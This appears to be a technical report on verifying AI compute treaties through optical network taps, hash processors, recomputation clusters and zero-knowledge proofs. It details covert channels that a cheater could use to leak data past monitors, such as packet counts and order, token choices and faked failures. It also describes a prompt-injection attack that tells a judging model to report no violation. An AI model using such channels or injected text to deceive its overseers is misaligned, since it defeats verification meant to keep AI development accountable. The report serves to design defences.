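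A component called an active warden rewrites these fields. It fills unused space with zeros, but the port and the starting number must be random, because anyone who can predict them may be able to hijack the connection. If one party supplied these random values, it could hide a message in them. The parties therefore use the shared coin flip to generate them jointly, in bulk beforehand, and the warden uses them in strict order.

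If the server picked port 40,000 and the next number on the list is 51,200, the warden writes 51,200 and records the pair in a table. When a reply arrives for port 51,200, the warden changes it back to 40,000. For the byte numbering, it stores the difference between the old and new starting values and applies it to every later packet in the connection. Neither party has to trust the warden, because each has its own device that receives a copy of the outgoing light and holds the same list of random numbers, so the device can compute what every rewritten field should contain.

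The warden also holds packets for about 10 milliseconds and sends them on a fixed schedule, because a server could otherwise encode data in the gaps between packets. This delay is tolerable for a chatbot, which may take 30 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or piece of a word).

Next, the verifier's hash processor hashes the contents of a fixed number of packets together, leaving out the headers so that the prover does not have to store them. The group must be large enough to keep the model's answers secret. If each packet held one token in a standard template and had its own hash, the verifier could hash the template with each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up every token of every answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. Grouping 100 packets under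 each hash prevents such guessing. It also reduces the verifier's storage for a cluster of 100,000 AI chips from about 200 petabytes a year to 2.

### Removing hidden signals from the hashes

The hashes leave on a separate fibre, and a splitter gives the prover a copy to compare with the hashes it calculates itself. But a rigged hash processor could send the correct hashes and still hide a message in the light's timing, wavelength or polarisation, which the prover's receiver might not detect.

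Cankaya's MIRI draft deals with this by sending the hashes through a gateway that the prover controls. A receiver in the gateway turns the light into electrical bits, and a second laser, also the prover's, turns the bits back into light. Only ones and zeros pass through the electrical stage, so any extra signal in the original light is lost. The gateway can also send the hashes in batches at fixed or random times, which removes any message hidden in their timing.

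The last device to handle the verifier's hashes belongs to the prover, who could use it to change them. To detect this, a second splitter after the gateway sends a copy of the outgoing light back to the verifier's hash processor, which compares the copy with what it sent. The prover can still clean the signal, but the hash processor will detect any changed hash.

All these copies need to travel in one direction only, or the connection could be used to send signals back. An optical isolator enforces this by letting light through one way and blocking it the other way. As further safeguards, Cankaya proposes that the receiving device contain no laser, that the sending device contain no light sensor, and that splitters on both sides of the isolator let the prover watch for light travelling backwards. There should never be any, so even a faint signal would justify an investigation.

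If the hash processor finds from the return copy that the gateway has altered a hash, it has to alert the verifier, but its only route out of the building runs through the gateway. The draft lists a secure alarm channel among its open questions. Digital signatures would solve part of the problem, because a hash that the prover had altered would no longer match its signature when it reached the verifier. But some signature schemes allow many valid signatures for the same message, and a rigged processor could hide data in its choice among them. The prover can check that a signature is valid but cannot recompute it without the verifier's secret key, so the parties would need a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

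The timing of the prover's comparison also matters, because a rigged processor could leak a whole 256-bit encryption key by sending it in place of a single SHA-256 hash, which is the same length. If the prover only watches a copy, it discovers the leak after the key has left. The gateway already stores the hashes briefly, so the prover could hold each batch until its own calculation matches. Cankaya and colleagues describe using the copy for observation and do not specify such a hold, but it seems worth adding.

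### Traffic and cost at the edge

One 400-gigabit link could carry all the text that a very large data centre produces. Cankaya and colleagues assume that 100,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper-generation chips each generate 2,000 tokens a second, and that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of standard formatting. Those 200 million tokens a second take up 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, which they round up to 400. Twelve copies of a published hash circuit can process about 410 gigabits a second, enough for this link, and they fill only 13% of a field-programmable chip that costs around $4,000.

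The estimate is high in one way, since most of the traffic is formatting that a provider could reduce by sending several tokens in each packet. But it counts only text answers, and model files, datasets and software updates also cross the edge of a data centre. Newer chips also generate more tokens than Hopper chips do. Cankaya had no data on what a typical AI data centre sends and receives.

To allow for this, Cankaya's cost estimate raises the assumed traffic for 200,000 chips 100-fold, from 600 gigabits to 60 terabits a second. Handling that much would take about 150 field-programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 transceivers, the modules that convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each. The total is $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre with the same number of chips, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add roughly 0.01%.

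This figure covers only parts, not guards, enclosures or engineering. It also seems to include only one processor per link, whereas the Secure Gateway Device needs a warden, a hash processor, a gateway and checking devices for both sides. Even ten times the parts would cost only about 0.1% of the data centre. The disks would cost more than the taps. Assuming the same wasteful formatting, a year of traffic from 100,000 chips would fill 1,260 petabytes of disk space, which Cankaya and colleagues price at about €22.5 million.

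An active tap can also be expensive when it fails, because all the traffic passes through it. A unit of 256 chips producing 385,000 tokens a second earns about $66,500 a day at $2 per million tokens, but nothing while its tap is broken. The prover would want spare devices on site and assurance that the verifier cannot cause a breakdown at will.

### What the parties still have to check in manufacture

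The cross-checks protect the prover if the verifier has rigged the hash processor, but they do not protect the verifier if the prover has rigged it. Cankaya and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that removing jointly trusted chips "sidesteps this entire class of supply-chain integrity problems".

If a trojan makes the verifier's processor send hashes of compliant traffic instead of the real traffic, the design cannot detect it. The prover will not object, the return copy will match what the processor sent, and the verifier will receive a record that shows no violation. The verifier therefore has to control its processor from the factory onwards.

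The design makes the problem smaller because each side needs only chips that it has its own reason to trust. Governments already build such equipment to protect their own secrets. Cankaya cites a German network card, the Infodas SDoT, which uses a field-programmable chip that a secure facility configures after manufacture. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO information classified as secret. This is good evidence that one side can satisfy itself that its own hardware is trustworthy, but a rival would have no reason to accept the German approval.

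| Part | Who has to be satisfied | What a rigged one could do |
|---|---|---|
| Splitter | Both | Leave part of the light out of the copy |
| Isolator | Both | Let signals travel backwards |
| Fibre and connectors | Both | Hide a second strand that bypasses the tap |
| Power supply | Both | Leak data through changes in current, or shut the tap down |
| Hash processor and its transceivers | Verifier | Report hashes of traffic that never crossed the link |
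| Gateway, its transceivers and the prover's checking devices | Prover | Pass on hidden signals or overlook a false hash |
| Random-number device | Each side, for its own | Make that side's numbers predictable |
| Warden | Neither, as long as both watch it | Interrupt the traffic |

Neither party is the obvious choice to provide the taps' power supply. If the prover provides it, the prover could disturb the voltage to make the verifier's processor malfunction. If the verifier provides it, the prover has another unfamiliar device to examine. Cankaya's draft leaves open how to power the taps.

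Transceivers will probably be the hardest parts for each side to secure on its own. Fast ones contain a complex signal processor, and their supply chain depends on both rivals. Chinese companies such as InnoLight are among the largest makers of transceivers, while American companies, including Marvell and Broadcom, design many of the signal processors.

The fibre that carries the hashes could avoid this difficulty. At one hash per 100 packets, 200 million packets a second produce 2 million hashes a second, or about 512 megabits a second. An old, simple 1-gigabit transceiver, which needs no such signal processor, could handle that. The fibre that carries the AI traffic itself is much faster, but the parties could divide the traffic among several slower links, which would require more hardware.

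### Testing the claim that glass is easy to inspect

The whole design depends on the splitters, which Cankaya argues are easy to inspect. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together. It has no transistors or firmware, and glass is transparent, so a microscope should reveal anything embedded in the joint.

An inspector also has to measure how the splitter divides the light, because a microscope will not show it. According to NEOX Networks' *Understanding Network TAPs vs SPAN Visibility*, manufacturers heat and stretch the two fibres until they fuse, measure the light from each output while they stretch, and stop when they reach the ratio they want.

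Inspectors would have to test the splitter at every wavelength the fibre can carry, because the amount of light that crosses between the strands depends on its wavelength. Manufacturers use the same process to make parts that separate two wavelengths instead of copying both. A prover could therefore install a splitter that copies the usual wavelength correctly but keeps a second one entirely on the main fibre, so that it never reaches the verifier's processor. The part might look normal under a microscope. An honest warden would block a signal at the second wavelength, but the parties are not supposed to rely on the warden's honesty.

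Some of the other parts contain more than glass. NEOX Networks describes a second common type of splitter, which uses thin films, and recommends the fused type for short, slower links. A film's effect depends on the thickness of its layers, which an ordinary microscope cannot measure. An isolator usually contains a magnet and a special crystal. It works well only within a certain range of wavelengths and always lets a little light through backwards. All these parts come in housings that could conceal electronics, so inspectors should X-ray or open some of them.

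The claim that splitters are "easy to inspect" holds up better if it means they are easy to test. A splitter has no memory and cannot change its behavior in response to a trigger. If it divides light correctly in the laboratory, it will do the same in the rack, apart from small, measurable effects of temperature and bending. Optical tests do no damage, so the parties can test every splitter instead of a sample. Either side can also make its own splitters for comparison. The parties would still have to prevent anyone from swapping a part after the test. Cankaya suggests making the parts easy to replace, so that either party can send one to a laboratory at short notice.

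### What can still get out

Several covert channels, or hidden ways of sending information, remain even if every part works as intended. Timing is the best studied. Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon calculated in 2014 that packet timing on a 1-gigabit link could carry at most 81,913 bits a second, a figure that Cankaya quotes. This theoretical maximum is equivalent to one bit for every full-sized packet. At that rate, sending out a 1-terabyte model would take about three years.

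The warden's fixed schedule removes the gaps between packets, but a cheating server can still vary how many packets it sends in each 10-millisecond window. On a 100-gigabit link, a window holds up to about 625,000 small packets, so the packet count can carry 19 bits per window, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of the packets can carry far more. Ten packets from ten different connections can leave in 3.6 million orders, enough to encode nearly 22 bits. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues would give each connection a fixed number of packets per window and send them in a fixed order. A cheater could then signal only by opening and closing connections.

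The model's answers are a much larger channel for hidden data. Rerunning a model can give slightly different numbers because of rounding, so a check that allows for this also lets a cheater choose between plausible tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves about 0.1 bits of hidden capacity per token. A compactly encoded token takes 16 to 32 bits, so a cheater could smuggle out one secret token for every 160 to 320 ordinary ones. With 200,000 chips running at full speed, that is about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a secretly trained 1-terabyte model in under three days. The tap cannot close this channel, and its remaining capacity depends on how exactly the recomputation servers can repeat the original work.

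Faked hardware failures could carry hidden data, but very little. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate that 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine hardware failures a day. If a failure interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the point where the answer stops can encode about 13 bits, so faked failures at that rate could carry roughly 1,000 bits a day.

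A leak that small is useless for stealing a model, but it could carry a short research result. Suppose a developer secretly tests 1,000 ways of training a model and wants to know which worked best. The answer fits into 10 bits, so a single pretended failure could deliver it. Cankaya and colleagues accept that trying to block every bit is probably futile. The tap is therefore weak against secret research that produces a short answer, though it is strong against cheating that produces a lot of output.

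Incoming traffic is even less restricted. The warden rewrites its headers but leaves the contents unchanged, because altering customers' prompts or pictures could make the service worse. So a prover could hide instructions for secret work in an ordinary-looking photograph. The device would hash the photograph, and an auditor could retrieve it later but might find nothing suspicious.

Undeclared work can therefore run as long as its results stay inside the cluster or leave in very small pieces. For example, an AI system could run experiments in the cluster and use the findings in its next experiments without sending any of them outside. The parties would need other ways to account for the chips' time, such as taps between the chips. The design also assumes that the tapped fibre is the only way data can leave, so enclosures have to prevent leakage by radio or through the power lines.

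### Taps inside the cluster

Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, and a tap on the links between them could reveal hidden training directly. However, recording all of this traffic is impractical. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips can exchange more than 200 terabits a second with the rest of the cluster, several hundred times the text output of 100,000 chips.

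The proposed solution puts a splitter on each of the unit's 256 outgoing fibres and connects the copies to an optical switch. The switch selects one fibre at a time at random, and a single field-programmable chip hashes that fibre's traffic. This covers about 0.01% of the unit's outgoing traffic, but the prover cannot predict which part. The equipment would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's $12 million price. Taps at lower levels of the network could cost up to 1.5%, and taps on the links to storage about 0.3% to 0.5%.

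These links are harder to split than those at the edge. The Secure Gateway Device sends out fresh light, so its designers can plan for the splitters. Inside the cluster, the splitter must take light from an existing link that may have little to spare. A typical splitter would leave 90% of the light on the main fibre and send 10% to the tap. Cankaya finds that this should work on single-mode fibre, the type used for longer distances, but not on the cheaper multimode fibre with standard cabling. Even on single-mode fibre, the loss could noticeably increase failures, because some links already receive unusually little light, as measurements from Meta's data centres show.

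The copy also has to be bright enough to read. At 56 billion symbols a second, a speed used in current 400-gigabit links, a good sensor would get between slightly less than the light it needs and nearly twice that amount, depending on the laser. At 112 billion symbols a second, even the best published sensor of this type would get only about 30% to 60% of the light it needs. The tap would then need an amplifier or a more sensitive kind of sensor, which adds cost and another part to check.

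Copper cables are a bigger obstacle, since splitters work only on light. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks connect 72 chips with copper, and tapping those cables would require at least a year of preparation and help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters. Cankaya expects that one of NVIDIA's planned 576-chip racks could train a model at the frontier of early 2026 without sending any of the training traffic over optical fibre.

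A shortage of optical switches could also delay the taps. An estimate from early 2026 put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Covering them all at one switch per 256 chips would take about 58,600 switches. Manufacturers made around 10,000 in 2023 and are forecast to make a little over 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore recommends starting at the edge, then adding storage links, and leaving the links between chips until later.

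### Prototypes and tests by late 2026

Cankaya and colleagues tested their design only in simulation. Their Python program processed about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100-gigabit link. Its slowness alone is not a serious objection, because Google already handles 37 gigabits a second with software on one ordinary server. But a simulation cannot show whether a gateway removes every optical signal, or what happens when two real processors give different results.

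Engineers have built most of the components separately. In 2020, researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into an active warden that works at 100 gigabits a second. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices with field-programmable chips to copy and timestamp its traffic. In both cases, one party controls the equipment, so neither case tests a setup in which rivals check each other. Cankaya notes that nobody has yet built an active warden directly in the circuits of a field-programmable chip, which would resist tampering better than the programmable switch.

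Amodo, whose pilot combines taps with recomputation on one rack, is also working on packet hashing and tap design. Its engineers are studying whether passive splitters work under realistic conditions at 53 to 112 billion symbols a second, which Cankaya's draft still treats as an open question. Corning, which makes optical fibre and splitters, has provided some evidence for the lower end of the range. It ran three types of 400-gigabit transceiver through its own tap module and measured how much spare light remained. It cautions that a real link would probably pass through several other cabling components, which would use up some of that margin.

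Amodo has also built a simpler device that limits how much data a tray of AI chips can exchange with others. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments showing that such limits can separate training from inference (running a finished model), because training needs far more communication. A limiter cannot replace a tap because it records nothing about the chips' work, but it could make large hidden training runs much slower.

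The software project *Fides* implements a packet-hashing tap with real cryptography but simulated workloads, and it passes 108 automated tests. It runs entirely on ordinary computers and leaves out physical taps and their installation, so it tests only the record-keeping.

Amodo has graded 17 areas of engineering work needed for taps and recomputation. *Fides* reports that Amodo rated only four as active, new types of tap as not started, and work on wardens against hidden signals as not on track. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that the same assessment also rated assurance of tap installation, physical security and audits as "not on track".

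A first demonstration of the Secure Gateway Device should be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to need a small team of engineers for a few months, one AI server, one verification server and a device built from field-programmable chips. Testing the central idea would require two teams to supply their own processors for the same fibre and each try to cheat without the other noticing.

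## Recomputation servers made from hardware neither side fully trusts

Recomputation servers are harder to trust than taps because they handle the prover's data in readable form and must run its models on fast AI chips, which have long supply chains. They also have to accept new programs whenever the parties change a rule or improve their screening software, whereas a tap can do one fixed job for years.

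Recomputation servers rerun only a sample of the work, and no customer is waiting for the result, so a few slow machines may be enough. Cankaya thinks the installation might fit into three racks, which guards can watch much more closely than an entire data centre.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that rivals could easily build a data centre that both trust, and they list it among the projects that have to start early. They also consider using the confidential computing features that some AI chips already have as a shortcut, but warn that these may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

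### Why a chip maker's signature is not enough

Confidential computing depends on remote attestation, the chip's signed report of the software it has loaded. The chip signs with a secret key, and its maker vouches for the key with a certificate. Companies use attestation to help protect their customers from hackers and dishonest employees. Anthropic, for example, describes a system in which customers' data is readable only on servers verified this way.

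Between states, an attestation mostly shifts the need for trust from the chip to its maker. Suppose the recomputation servers in a Chinese data centre use NVIDIA chips. The American verifier may trust NVIDIA, but the chips sit in a Chinese building for years. If Chinese engineers extract the signing key from one of them, they can sign reports about programs that never ran. If the data centre is American, the Chinese verifier has to believe that NVIDIA has never given the US government a valid key and would refuse a secret order to do so. With such a key, ordinary software could produce reports that appear to come from a genuine chip.

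Cankaya thinks rivals are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments". In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang make a similar objection to any scheme that depends on a few companies' proprietary chips. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

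Commercial experience with attestation is also mixed. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and waited to see whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only on hardware with attestation. Three providers are too few to support a general conclusion, and a prompt can leak before it reaches the protected machine. Still, the case illustrates that a valid attestation covers only part of a system. Attestations are worth collecting because a cheater would have to forge them, but neither state should base a verdict on them alone.

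### A small controller and a fast machine

Cankaya proposes that each party use fast AI chips it does not trust, controlled by a much smaller device that it does trust. This section calls the small device the controller (the draft's "instructor") and the fast hardware the machine (the draft's "executor").

Suppose the verifier challenges a record in which a model answered a customer's question. The prover supplies the original traffic, and the verifier's controller checks it against the hash that the tap sent at the time. The controller then keeps back the claimed result and sends the machine only the inputs, which include the prompt, the model and the settings needed to repeat the work exactly. The machine runs the model and returns its own result, which the controller compares with the claimed one.

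A rigged machine therefore has to compute the result or guess it. It has a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no result but practically no chance of guessing a 256-bit hash, so the controller should ask for a long result. Cankaya's example is an activation tensor, the large set of numbers that a model computes internally at one step. The prover can record a hash of one tensor from deep in the model. Since that tensor depends on nearly everything computed before it, the hash works as a fingerprint of the whole calculation.

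Using the tensor also allows a faster check. Models generate an answer one token at a time but can process a finished answer in a single pass, so the controller could send the machine the whole answer and have it return only the internal numbers. The machine would then have the claimed answer, but still not the fingerprint it has to match.

The controller needs to do only simple tasks, such as comparing bits, managing memory and checking that both parties have signed a program before it runs, so engineers can build a circuit small enough to verify formally. The closest precedent Cankaya found is TrustGuard, an academic design in which a small "sentry" repeats a processor's arithmetic and holds back its output until the results match. The sentry takes 3,543 lines of hardware description code, and its designers built a prototype on a field-programmable chip. TrustGuard assumes a single sentry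 that everyone trusts, whereas Cankaya would give each party its own controller. The controllers may need custom circuits, but the other parts can be standard stock.

Withholding the claimed answer from the verifier's machine fails if the prover can send it there another way. The prover supplies the settings and the weights, so if it has rigged the machine, it could hide the answer in an unused field or in the last digits of the weights. The controller should therefore accept only a short, fixed list of settings, and only weights that match a hash the prover committed to beforehand. An outside accomplice could also hide the answer in the original prompt, but would need to know it before the model gave it, so this would not help a prover send out the results of new secret work.

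Withholding the result does not keep the prompt and the weights secret, because the machine still handles them in readable form. A rigged machine can also make an honest prover look guilty by returning wrong results. The prover needs protection from both leaks and false accusations, which is one reason to have more than one such system.

### Three clusters and one verdict

Cankaya recommends at least three small clusters, each with its own controller and fast machine. The prover chooses the hardware for one, the verifier for another, and a third party for the last. The clusters are in the prover's data centre but cut off from its other networks. Splitters give each cluster the same inputs, and one-way links carry the challenges in and the verdict out.

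Each cluster reassembles the packets, checks their hashes, reruns the work and looks for violations. The clusters then compare their verdicts. If all three match, the verdict goes to both parties. If they differ, nothing leaves the installation and the parties investigate.

Under this rule, the prover's own cluster would not confirm a verdict with extra data in it, so a rigged verifier cluster could not use the verdict to leak a secret. The prover's cluster would presumably confirm any verdict that suits the prover, so the verifier relies on its own cluster and the third party's, either of which can block a false "no violation" verdict.

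A third cluster also makes disagreements easier to interpret, since with only two, every mismatch would be one party's word against the other's. But it means that another party's equipment handles the prover's secrets, and that any one of three clusters can block a result. A prover that expects to fail a check could cause long delays by making its own cluster disagree every time, though it would never obtain a clean result that way.

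Separate hardware does not help if all the clusters run the same faulty program. Some rules concern what a model was used for, and Cankaya expects the parties to use AI models to judge this. A prover could hide text in a record that tells the judging model to report no violation, an attack called prompt injection. If all three clusters use the same model, the same text might fool them all. Cankaya cites a protocol that allows such a model only four answers: true, false, unsure and error. This limits what the model can leak but doesn't make it harder to fool.

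### How a shared flaw changes the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that the prover has a 10% chance of subverting the verifier's cluster and a 10% chance of subverting the third party's. If the clusters differ enough for these events to be independent, the prover has a 1% chance (10% × 10%) of subverting both. Because the prover already controls its own cluster, this is also the chance that it can deceive the verifier.

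If there is also a 2% chance that the two clusters share a flaw that lets the prover take over both at once, the total risk becomes 2% + (98% × 1%), or about 3%. Two-thirds of that risk comes from the shared flaw.

| Change to the example | Chance that the verifier is deceived |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| Halve the separate risk of each cluster to 5% | 2.2% |
| Add a fourth cluster with a separate risk of 10% and the same shared flaw | 2.1% |
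| Halve the chance of a shared flaw to 1% | 2.0% |
| Remove the shared flaw | 1.0% |

In this example, making the clusters less alike helps more than strengthening each one or adding another. Cankaya therefore wants them to have different supply chains and hardware, and to share as little code as possible. This is hard with AI chips. NVIDIA and AMD design different processors, but both depend on TSMC to make their most advanced chips, so someone who compromised TSMC might be able to tamper with both. Clusters with different chips can also still use the same brand of memory, network card or math library.

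Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real state adversary, so the 3% has no meaning outside the example. An attacker who obtains the parts lists will also look first for parts that appear on more than one. Aircraft and spacecraft have long used redundant computers that compare their outputs, but mainly to guard against accidental faults rather than deliberate attacks on a shared weakness.

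### Getting identical results from different machines

Different chips tend to give slightly different results for the same calculation because of rounding, which is a problem for a system that needs both diverse hardware and exact agreement. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. AI chips perform billions of such additions, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles together.

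If the parties have to tolerate small differences in recomputed results, a cheater can hide data in them. Hiding 0.1 bits per token could be enough to carry a secret model out past a tap. Honest clusters may also disagree with one another, so the controller can no longer rely on comparing hashes.

One solution is a check that ignores small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) compresses a model's internal numbers into a short code that stays similar when only the rounding changes. In the paper's tests, it detected every unauthorised change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms, and it works across different types of chip. This is good enough for a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, but less suitable for a treaty, because a state could keep its cheating within the tolerance.

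Another solution is to make the results independent of how many requests share a batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, did this in 2025, but lost about 20% of the system's speed. In April 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported doing it for its V4 models with minimal overhead.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that neither change is necessary because most of the variation that looks random is not. Repeated runs in standard, unmodified software gave identical results down to the last bit when the chip type, software, weights, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. Two cards of the same type from different cloud companies also gave matching results. The only truly random results came from code that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which affected some models with weights compressed to integers.

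Of the details the prover must record, only the batch size changes while a model is running, so the extra record is one number per step. The contents of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, so the verifier's cluster can check one customer's answer without seeing anyone else's. When a system mixes different stages of work in one batch, it must also record each request's stage and length.

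The recomputation does not need the same type of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. For one function, it looks up the chip's output in a 4-gigabyte table that covers every possible 32-bit input. In a test on Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, the program matched all 71 million values compared in one attention block at a sequence length of 4,000 tokens. It also matched a different part of the model on all four types of chip tested.

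This matters for trust because a cluster of ordinary processors can produce results identical to those of a cluster of AI chips, even though the two have different suppliers. Both the United States and China make general-purpose processors at home, so each could come closer to Cankaya's rule of relying only on domestic chips. But the program covers only NVIDIA chips, and it has not yet reproduced the mixture-of-experts design of most leading models, which uses only part of the model for each token. Cankaya inspected the code of one such model and found that it needs no new kinds of arithmetic.

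Ordinary processors are slow, but they only need to check a small sample of answers. Cankaya calculates how many processors it would take to check 3,200 answers of 6,000 tokens each in a day, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. Three modern server processors could do the basic arithmetic, but imitating the original hardware's rounding probably raises the number to at least 30. If one answer in a thousand is false, a sample of this size has a 96% chance of including at least one false answer.

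That figure needs a qualification, because the 3,200 answers come from only 50 batches of 64. A cheater who adds an undeclared request to a batch falsifies the record of the whole batch. If one batch record in a thousand is false, checking 50 batches gives only a 5% chance of catching one. The verifier should therefore pick one answer from each of 3,200 batches. This takes about as much computing, because the only information the program needs about each batch is its size.

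Exact results can also expose a false record. Switching between two older versions of NVIDIA's software changed the model's internal numbers by 1% to 5%, so a prover that misreports its software is likely to be caught. The results are weaker evidence of batch size. When models processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size stopped affecting the results, so an undeclared request would leave no trace in them. DeepSeek's method removes the effect of batch size altogether. Cankaya suggests that a treaty might have to require software whose results depend on batch size, so the software whose results are easiest to reproduce may not be the best for verification.

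Training is harder to repeat exactly than inference because it more often uses code that adds numbers in the order they arrive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips. The slowdown would be much larger for one common way of dividing a large model among chips, because existing settings for repeatability cut communication speed by 64% to 89%. They propose custom software to avoid this but have not built it yet.

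### Whose machine and whose enclosure

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, assumes that some differences will remain and examines how much data they could carry. A device controlled by the verifier records hashes of all the traffic while it is still encrypted. The verifier later picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well.

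In information theory, if the permitted computation gives the token that was actually sent a probability of *p*, the prediction leaves −log₂ *p* bits of information unexplained. A probability of 50% leaves 1 bit, and a probability of 99% leaves about 0.014 bits. An answer of 1,000 tokens, each predicted with 99% probability, could hide about 14 bits. The parties can set a limit on this total instead of arguing about whether a small mismatch was a rounding error.

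The paper proposes three ways to do the recomputation without revealing the prover's secrets. These three and Cankaya's arrangement of clusters each divide the trust differently.

| Method | What the verifier relies on | What the prover relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's machine in an enclosure the verifier controls | The enclosure keeps out any help, and the machine does not already hold the answer | The enclosure contains no hidden sensors |
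| Verifier's machine in an enclosure the prover controls | Its own machine | The enclosure lets nothing out except the verdict |
| Three clusters | Its own cluster or the third party's | Its own cluster, the outgoing link and the enclosure |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and its own checking program | The mathematics and its own proving program |

Recomputation on the prover's machine protects secrecy better, since the weights and prompts never reach a rival's chips. But the verifier cannot tell what the machine is really doing. If the prover loaded it with a copy of all past answers before the enclosure closed, the machine could look up the right answer instead of recomputing it. To prevent this, the verifier would need to empty the machine's memory first and strictly limit what goes in afterwards.

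Using the verifier's own machine makes the check much stronger, but keeping the prover's secrets safe then depends entirely on the prover's enclosure. Cankaya considers it much more achievable to limit hidden signals to less than a few kilobits a second than to eliminate them. At 1 kilobit a second, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second, and a description of a new training method might take a minute. This limit seems acceptable for protecting weights, but not the short secrets that rival developers may value just as much.

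### Proofs that replace trusted machines

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a verifier's machine in the prover's data centre. The prover first publishes a commitment to a model's weights. When the verifier challenges an answer, the prover's computers produce a file that proves the committed model gave that answer, without revealing the weights. The verifier checks the file on its own premises, using a computer it trusts. A rigged chip in the data centre could spoil a proof, but it could not make the verifier accept a false one, provided that the mathematics and the checking program are sound.

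The obstacle has been slow proof generation. zkLLM, an earlier system, took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a much faster system that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its performance on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. One H100 chip can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and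 checking it takes about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Each chip does about 72 times less work than in ordinary use, or 94 times less under the heaviest load tested.

Proving every request would take far too much computing, but a treaty needs only a sample. At the reported speed, one H100 could prove 3,200 requests of this length in a little over eight hours. The proofs would fill 60 gigabytes, and the verifier could check them one after another in about 15 hours. If the verifier challenged one request in 100,000, the proofs would add less than 0.1% to the prover's computing. On these figures, the extra computing is no longer the main objection to using such proofs for inference. Anthropic suggests they could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

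The remaining objections concern what a proof covers. Proof systems work with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that earlier systems therefore prove a slightly different computation from the one the chip performed. If the two computations can produce different tokens, the parties again have to tolerate mismatches. Cankaya's rounding program could in principle run inside a proof, but nobody knows how much extra computation this would take.

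Most systems also require the prover to publish the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers, which a leading developer may want to keep secret. Researchers have found a way to hide it, but only for an older and simpler type of network. A proof that an approved model gave an answer also doesn't show that the use was permitted, so the prover would need a second proof that a screening program had checked the answer and found nothing wrong.

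The risk of software errors replaces some of the risk from hardware. FlashProve comes with a fast checking program and a slow reference version written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the published paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly, and someone has to compare them by hand. An error in the checking program could let a false proof through, so the verifier has to study that program most carefully. The prover should worry more about the proving program, because an error there could reveal the prover's secrets. Each side can study the published code itself, without access to the other's building.

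A proof also cannot show that the prover did nothing else with its chips. The training scheme that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose still needs a network tap, because a trainer could otherwise commit to a consistent record of work it never did. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years and add 2% to 10% to the trainer's costs. They contrast this with an earlier estimate, cited by Baker and colleagues, that proofs would make training 500,000 times more expensive. The comparison favors the new scheme because the 2% to 10% excludes the cost of producing the proofs. The scheme does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, which are both important to the leading developers.

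### Prototypes and what they leave untested

By late 2026, developers had working versions of several parts of this system, but nobody had publicly tested three rival clusters together. Cankaya has published the rounding program as an unoptimised proof of concept, and Anthropic has released FlashProve for anyone to use. The ICML paper only sketches a plan for a prototype. The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing do not test rival clusters either.

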